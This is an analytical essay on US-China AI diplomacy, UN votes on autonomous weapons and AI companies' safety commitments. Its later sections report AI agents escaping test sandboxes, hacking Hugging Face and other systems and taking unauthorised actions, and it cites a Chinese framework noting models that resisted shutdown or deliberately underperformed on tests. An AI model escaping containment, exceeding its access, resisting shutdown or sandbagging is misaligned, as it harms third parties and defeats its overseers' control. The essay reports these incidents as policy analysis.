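The two presidents discussed AI at all three of their meetings.

| Meeting | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI | Subjects and powers of the talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |
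| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and more cooperation, plus an understanding about human control of military AI | Content, timing and enforcement |

Reuters described the talks planned for mid-September as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office (Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). The agreement at the summit that followed contained so little that the two governments could describe it in almost the same words. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry's statement called it AI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). When only one side reports an agreement, outsiders should therefore be careful about assuming that the other side sees it the same way.

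Neither government has given up much for the channel so far, and both have reasons to want one even if each is determined to build superintelligence first. In 2026 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into several computer systems, including an Australian government health data portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it wasn't an attack, and both governments would benefit from that call.

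China may also value the talks as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States. In an earlier round in 2024, Beijing seemed to treat AI talks largely this way, much as it had treated climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans treated the AI talks as a specialised discussion of security risks. A government that wants calmer relations will agree to a dialogue on almost any subject.

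The channel could become more informative if the two sides used it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Those rules would impose costs on companies, and a government that reported an accident before the other side discovered it would be admitting a failure and revealing something about what its systems can do. A government that wanted to hide its progress would be much less likely to make that report than to sign up for the channel.

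### What Trump and Xi refused in Shenzhen

Trump gave up very little in Shenzhen. He rejected global regulation on the day Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Washington kept the new rule on data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries had opposed the rule. Trump said afterwards that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none. Xi did not publicly commit China to any restriction on its own AI development.

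Trump's promise of guardrails was a change. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Between then and the promise, his party did badly in the midterm elections and a series of technology outages led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Those pressures may have made him more willing to accept a limit, but they also gave him a reason to announce one even if he didn't want it. KJZZ reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

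The understanding on military AI had just as little detail. Bessent described it on television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. On 28 November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

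### Would either accept a stronger agreement?

MIRI finds China's statements encouraging and presents them as demonstrating a "desire to coordinate" on AI. Almost all the evidence in its memo is statements, including speeches by Chinese leaders, declarations that China signed, and warnings from scientists such as Yi Zeng, who can't commit the government to anything. The memo also mentions that China founded an AI safety institute in February 2025, which is an action, but one that required little of China.

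The most useful item in the memo is probably the new version of the safety framework that TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published in September 2026. In it, the committee warned that AI showed a "self-accelerating trend" and might outrun human control, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately did badly on tests. Like Beijing's calls for self-reliance in chips, the framework was meant to guide people at home, in this case mainly engineers and regulators, so officials had less reason to write it for effect. It is decent evidence that some Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but it doesn't show what they would give up to prevent it.

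Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects much less. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest. The two would share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control, and learn what precautions the other takes.

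This proposal depends less on what governments say than MIRI's does, because each country would take its precautions whatever the other did. Sheehan adds that Americans don't have to take Chinese officials at their word when they say they take a risk "very seriously", because a detailed conversation often reveals whether they have thought about it. He is probably right, since it is hard to discuss tests convincingly without having run any. But as he acknowledges, a government can understand a risk well and still decide to take it.

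Sheehan also says that the United States shouldn't offer China looser chip controls in return for more safety work, because half-hearted safety work doesn't succeed. This argument is strong for research and testing, where outsiders would struggle to judge the effort, but weaker for a limit that inspectors can check. If China agreed to cap its training runs in order to get chips, its motive wouldn't matter much as long as the cap held. Refusing to bargain would also prevent the United States from learning what China would want in return for an agreement.

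In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how an agreement to limit AI should end. He assumes that the governments signing it would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His reasons are that leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement would probably share this fear.

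The 2023 statement is one sentence long and binds nobody, and the people who signed it don't control American or Chinese policy. Finke's other ground is more reasonable, since he is describing a future in which governments have already agreed to negotiate. But they might negotiate for different reasons. The United States might want to freeze its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, and China might want an end to chip controls.

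The assumption affects Finke's advice, because he reasons that governments with a strong fear of AI would care less about sovereignty, precedent and verifying that a condition had been met. He therefore ranks accuracy, meaning how well a condition for relaxing the limit tracks the real danger, above all three. If governments were less afraid than he assumes, they would insist on conditions that each side could check for itself, and his ranking would suit them badly.

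### What inspecting data centres would show

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI, describes what a verified limit might look like. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The ban would have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members would find existing chips, track new ones, and put them in monitored data centres. Inspectors could make challenge visits to suspicious sites.

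Scher and colleagues admit that such an agreement would have major drawbacks. Members would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could leak sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

Agreeing to inspections would be far more informative than anything the two governments have agreed to so far because, as with missile factories, a government that planned to cheat would have much more to lose from them. Suppose an analyst who has heard Xi's speeches thinks there is a 30% chance that China would accept a verified limit and keep to it, and that half of willing governments but 5% of unwilling ones would let foreign inspectors visit any data centre they chose. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so if China agreed to such visits, her estimate would rise to about 81%.

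If China refused, her estimate would fall only to about 18%, because half of willing governments would refuse too. They might fear that inspectors would see military work or steal a company's model weights. The United States, whose companies have the most valuable weights, would have at least as much reason to refuse. Refusing inspectors who only counted chips and measured electricity use would be stronger evidence of bad faith.

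Inspectors would also have to choose the sites. A government that planned to cheat could safely open one showpiece data centre, just as Syria handed over the chemicals it had declared. It also would not need a large secret site to break the limit. About 750 chips, the threshold in the November rule, can together perform up to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Running at 40% of that speed, they would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

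The November rule already moves the United States towards part of this system. Exporters must now find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and officials would want similar records to enforce a treaty. But a government that only wanted to win the AI race would collect them too, and Washington has not publicly offered to show China the same records for American data centres. Offering to exchange these records would reveal something about both governments, because China would have to decide whether to share its own, and the United States would have to follow through if China agreed.

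## Military AI: declarations compared with weapons programmes

Governments have made many declarations about AI in weapons while buying such weapons, so an analyst can compare the two records. A *lethal autonomous weapons system* is one that, once a person switches it on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what the weapon does. A drone that a pilot steers to its target by remote control doesn't count, while some weapons that contain no AI do.

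### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on these weapons every year from 2023 to 2025, and each went a little further than the last. In October 2026 its First Committee, where every member state can vote on disarmament matters, approved another.

| Vote | Main request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A report by the UN Secretary-General | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining |
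| December 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining |
| December 2025 | Completion of the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| October 2026 (committee) | Negotiations | 163 for, 5 against |

The first two results come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the third from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and the last from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Small changes from year to year mean little. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and 164 in the full Assembly a month later.

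Russia has voted against the UN resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons every year. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025 and 2026. In the first committee vote, in 2023, India voted no and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Neither voted no in October 2026, when the five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

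The American reservation point may not have moved when the country's vote switched from yes to no. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2024, when the United States voted yes for the second time, it vigorously opposed giving anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It could vote for that year's resolution because the resolution contained no such mandate. By the end of 2025, the country had a new president and the resolution mentioned future negotiations. Either change could explain the no vote, but neither administration accepted negotiations that might have constrained it.

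Voting yes was easy for most of the 163 states, which have no advanced autonomous weapons to give up. A no vote is more informative, because few governments want to side with North Korea against most of the world. Suppose 5% of the states that would accept binding rules vote no, as do half of those that would not. An analyst who starts with a 30% estimate that a state would accept binding rules would then lower it to about 4% after a no vote, but raise it only to about 45% after a yes. Even so, a state that refuses rules nobody could verify might accept rules that inspectors could check.

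### The talks in Geneva

Russia said in 2023 that the resolution would undermine the expert group working in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. India also prefers that forum and has called a binding treaty premature. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. If Russia had objected only to the choice of forum, it should have been easier to satisfy in Geneva.

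In early September 2026 the expert group agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states wanted to start negotiating, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. But it also reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethics, and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable and explainable.

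Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that talks ran late into the night because states such as the United States and Russia, which prefer national guidelines, objected. These objections are more informative than the final agreement, because all 128 members could accept the text and their acceptance therefore doesn't show how their positions differ. A government that thought the text could never affect its weapons would have had little reason to argue over it for so long.

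When the convention's members met again in November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists mainly blamed Russia, so moving to the forum Russia preferred had not removed its objections. The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes, and that possibility allowed both supporters and opponents of a treaty to accept the outcome.

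The Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group had warned in March that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty could be stricter, because no opponent could veto it, but the states with the largest programmes would probably stay out.

### The summit in A Coruña

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces voluntary principles. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a list of 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits, and China had endorsed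 only the first.

Whether a government signed the non-binding list is weak evidence about its weapons programmes. The Trump administration dislikes international rules on AI of almost any kind, and strained relations between Washington and Europe reportedly made some other governments hesitate to sign. Ukraine signed while fighting a war with AI-guided drones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

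### How China can support a ban

In April 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. In a paper that month it listed the basic features of such a weapon:

- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
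- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- It learns by itself, and may expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five features, because it might attack his own troops and he couldn't call it off. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The working definition in the Geneva talks is much broader and covers systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

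The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack. The Geneva definition seems to cover the Harpy, but the Chinese one does not, because the drone attacks only radars and does not learn in flight. China has since displayed its own very similar drone, the ASN-301.

Suppose a state plans to spend $10 billion on armed drones, including $6 billion for models that choose their own targets. A ban under the Geneva definition would force it to give up the $6 billion programme. A ban covering only weapons with all five Chinese features would not require it to give up anything, so it would support that ban whether or not it was willing to accept a real limit. Its support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of its willingness either way.

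In 2022 China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, with features like those above, and acceptable ones, which people could suspend at any time. China's support for banning the unacceptable kind is almost no evidence of whether it would accept limits on the weapons that armies are developing. Other governments could learn more by asking China to support a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets but have an off switch. The narrower ban might still be worth having, especially if later negotiations broadened it.

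The United States defines autonomous weapons broadly but refuses a binding ban on them. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A government with this policy is free to build the same drones as one that supports a ban but defines the weapons narrowly.

### What armed forces are buying

The table shows four purchases for which figures are public.

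| Programme | Money and numbers | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (United States, 2023–25) | About $1 billion over two years, for thousands of cheap drones and other uncrewed systems | Varies; the Switchblade 600 drone circles and then strikes | Pick the Switchblade's target |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (United States) | $8.9 billion planned for fiscal years 2025–29, for a possible fleet of about 1,000 | Flies itself alongside crewed fighters | Authorise any attack, according to the Air Force |
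| Auterion guidance kits (bought by the Pentagon for Ukraine, 2025) | About $50 million for 33,000 kits | Steers a drone to a chosen target even if jamming cuts its radio link | Pick the target |
| Harpy (bought by China in the 1990s) | Reportedly about $55 million | Finds and attacks radars | Choose the area and launch it |

The oldest weapon has the most autonomy because a radar's transmissions make it easy to detect, whereas a soldier or a lorry is much harder to recognise. Funding also doesn't guarantee delivery. Replicator was supposed to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025 but had reportedly delivered only hundreds.

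American policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of most new autonomous weapons, but a weapon that chooses its own targets can meet both requirements. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, partly because Anthropic would not let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including unarmed ones, for fiscal year 2026. Frudd reports that on 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

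China doesn't publish budgets for individual weapons, and wartime evidence about Russia comes largely from Ukraine. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the threat, though it also published a list of the drone's components. Activists told CNA that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. Public information often doesn't show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

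As in other arms races, these purchases don't show whether the buyers would accept a verified ban, but they suggest why verification would be difficult. The guidance kits in Ukraine follow a target that a person has picked, and new software might let similar hardware pick the target itself. An inspector who opened the drone could see the same parts in either case. A government willing to give up such weapons might still vote against a treaty because it couldn't tell whether its rivals had given them up.

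### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words. China's official summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Because both governments reported the statement, outsiders can be fairly sure that both agreed to it.

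Neither government seems to have given up anything it wanted. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review, and no public evidence suggests that China planned to let a computer order a launch. Even the Soviet Union, which feared a surprise attack that would kill its leaders, considered and rejected a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s. It instead built Perimeter, a system that left the last step to officers in a bunker.

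The statement may still have been a small concession by China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it, but China waited another six months. The United States had been trying for some time to overcome China's reluctance to discuss nuclear weapons, so China may have seen even one sentence about them as something to bargain with.

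A vote a year later suggests that the promise has limits. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no, but China did not.

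The resolution goes further than the Lima statement. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, leaving a president six minutes to decide. The president still makes the decision, which is consistent with the Lima statement, but running the warning system without human supervision would violate the resolution. The nuclear powers may have wanted to keep the option of running warning systems this way. They also tend to resist the Assembly's demands about their arsenals in general, so their no votes are only modest evidence that they plan to automate these systems.

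### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent has given the only detailed account of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI, and he described it in three ways in one television interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

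The first version might rule out a drone that picks its own targets. The third would allow a general to order an offensive and then let ten thousand drones choose whom to kill. None of the purchases in the table would violate the third version, and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command could probably operate under it too.

China's account differed again and did not mention military decisions. According to Global Times, which relied on the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports that Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so the Chinese version contained nothing new. Bessent also had a reason to emphasise the conversation's importance, because he was presenting it as a major achievement of a trip that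 The Korea Times judged to have produced few tangible victories.

The two leaders could have put something about AI in writing. On the same day, they and President Putin issued a declaration on nuclear risks, UN reform, fuel supplies and immunity for state officials, which all three governments published in similar versions, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026). None of the declaration's four points concerned AI. Trump and Xi would have given up almost nothing by repeating the Lima sentence, though Putin may have objected, or nobody may have suggested it.

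Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. If so, neither side gave up anything in that competition. Congress could have made a more demanding commitment by passing two bills that Senator Mark Kelly had introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but it had passed neither by the time of the summit.

### When a free promise can still help

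A promise to do what a government already prefers may still be useful if each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in Kydd's models of trust. Suppose the United States and China each most want both countries to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but each would rather automate unless it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to keep human control. If the Lima statement raised China's estimate from 45% to 55%, China's best choice changed from automating to keeping human control, although neither side gave anything up.

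A government planning to automate would make the same promise, because it does better if the promise keeps its rival cautious than if the rival automates as well. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out this problem in 1990. In theory, the promise should therefore persuade nobody, but such talk often works in practice. When the economist Gary Charness tested a game of this kind in 2000, players who could first announce what they would do mostly told the truth and cooperated far more often. But they were playing for small sums and knew each other's payoffs, whereas governments have to guess.

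The incentives to build autonomous battlefield drones are closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma. A drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link is useful whether or not the enemy has one too. An enemy's promise of restraint doesn't remove the temptation to build such drones, so limits on them need a way to detect and punish cheating.

A promise also has to be precise enough for others to know what to expect. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The Lima statement is fairly useful by this standard, because most people know what a decision to use nuclear weapons is. Bessent's three versions are less useful,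 because each army can choose the one it prefers.

In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed the INF Treaty. The five main nuclear powers repeated the declaration in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began hinting at nuclear use. The words may have added to trust in 1985, but Gorbachev also soon backed them with inspections and troop cuts. No comparable steps followed in 2022.

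The Lima promise may also become harder to keep. In 2024 the Pentagon expected China to hold much of its nuclear force at higher readiness by 2030. Forces that must fire within minutes leave people less time to check a warning, which makes automation more tempting. The United States and China could prepare for that by telling each other which steps between a warning and a launch always require a person, and how long that person has to decide. In September they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work would be a natural place for this exchange. Sharing these details would be a concession, because they would reveal how a government's forces work, and a rival could compare them with what its intelligence services already knew.

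## What AI companies have given up for the limits they endorse

Arms control treaties limit weapons that governments own, but an agreement on AI would mainly restrict private companies, because they own the most advanced systems. These companies know better than any government what a limit would cost them, and they could lobby against it or hide work from inspectors. A negotiator therefore has to estimate what companies would accept as well as what states would.

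### What the companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in 2024. A company that broke a commitment faced no penalty. The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it did not apply to the products the companies were already selling.

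*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that slowing AI development "would likely be a good thing", and that OpenAI's chief scientist called in early September for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had shared safety standards. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

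On 29 September leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the one-page document calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or a standard way of testing.

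As with states, a willing company is one that would accept a binding limit if its rivals were bound too. An unwilling company could readily sign the Accord, because none of the four layers limits how powerful a model may be or how quickly a company may build it, and a voluntary accord might even persuade Congress that no law is needed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, but they may have had reasons unrelated to limits.

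Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, saw the same weakness in the 2023 commitments. He argued before the 2024 election, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, that they had not made the companies' claims credible. He suggested neutral auditors, who could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and rewards for whistleblowers, such as an employee who reports that a company carefully chose which model its auditors saw. The Accord asks for auditors, but its four layers don't include rewards for whistleblowers.

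### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the others in discussion with the rest of the team.

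The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models of that kind and so had nothing to label. They did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is higher than its individual scores allow.)

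These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero, and it might have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details could help a thief.

A high score also doesn't show that a company gave anything up. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that met the researchers' standard for sharing information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mostly screened companies instead of constraining them, as von Stein argued about the IMF's rules. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what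 they changed because of a commitment, which an analyst would need to know.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

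Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to back down, and in February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it refused work the Pentagon considered authorised. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under this ruling, and Anthropic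 said it was considering a further challenge.

This refusal is probably the best evidence of cost tolerance among the companies' recent actions. Anthropic could have avoided the cost by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon had no interest in making Anthropic look principled. It's harder to say how large a cost Anthropic accepted. If it expected to lose only the contract, its first refusal shows that the two restrictions were worth at least that much to it. It still refused after the designation, when it could see that it would lose contractors' business too. But by then it could hope to win in court, and if it thought its chances were even, this later refusal shows only that the restrictions were worth at least about half the loss it faced.

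A company unwilling to accept a binding limit on training might also have refused the Pentagon. It might have feared the publicity if Claude helped to kill the wrong people, or the anger of its own staff. Anthropic had also set the two restrictions itself, and a company can insist on deciding how customers use its product while opposing any law about what it may build. If 40% of willing companies and 30% of unwilling ones would have refused, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and an analyst who began with a 30% estimate that Anthropic would accept such a limit should raise it to about 36%.

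The Pentagon also gave something up when it chose to do without Claude, which it had been using. That choice is some evidence that it values its freedom to use AI in autonomous weapons, though it may only have objected to letting a supplier set the terms.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In the same month as the designation, Anthropic gave up a limit on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks, had defined levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, say the old version committed the company to pause development of a model that became too capable for its safeguards until its safeguards were adequate. The third version, which Anthropic (2026) released on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

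Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for dropping its commitment to pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The company reasoned that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that a company that had paused could no longer do useful safety research.

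People still disagree about how much the company had promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader conceded that an earlier explanation of such policies had not explicitly mentioned pausing while others continued. But it had stated that developers would delay "if needed", and the reader thought it would be odd to read into that the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying".

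A promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until the conditions for a pause are close. Anthropic had little reason to drop its promise unless it thought it might soon have to keep it, so the change suggests that Anthropic valued keeping its word less than the ground it expected to lose by pausing alone. We can't infer from this what Anthropic would accept if its rivals paused too. A company would want to drop a promise that bound only itself whether or not it was willing to pause alongside its rivals, and it could give Kaplan's explanation in either case.

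The episode reveals more about the value of such promises. Anthropic had bound itself to limits, but the penalty for removing them turned out to be mainly criticism. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. Many of these observers expected Anthropic to keep making some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business.

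That forecast may have been too pessimistic. In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause came six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. However, a company whose models have just misbehaved has strong reasons of its own to stop and find out why.

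### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Over the next three months, OpenAI held back several pieces of work, including reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

| What OpenAI held back | When | What happened next |
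|---|---|---|
| RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks between the July attack and mid-August | Training resumed under stricter controls |
| Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | Both resumed after security repairs |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, shelved on 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

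OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, after finding in early August that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading company had committed to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber risks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that making the company's research environments secure brought "great cost and delays", but gives no sum. OpenAI did estimate that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% of the computing power used to run them. It therefore needs roughly one extra chip for every five running a monitored model, for as long as the model runs. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the August pause while the largest runs were on hold, according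 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Even a company unwilling to accept limits would very probably have paused, just as a chemical company that opposed all regulation would still shut down a leaking plant. OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies, and the victims of another attack might sue. An agent that could break into Hugging Face might also damage OpenAI's own systems. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI.

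OpenAI's September pause in training followed the same pattern. It came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. The pause lasted about as long as the repairs, and OpenAI decided when the repairs were good enough.

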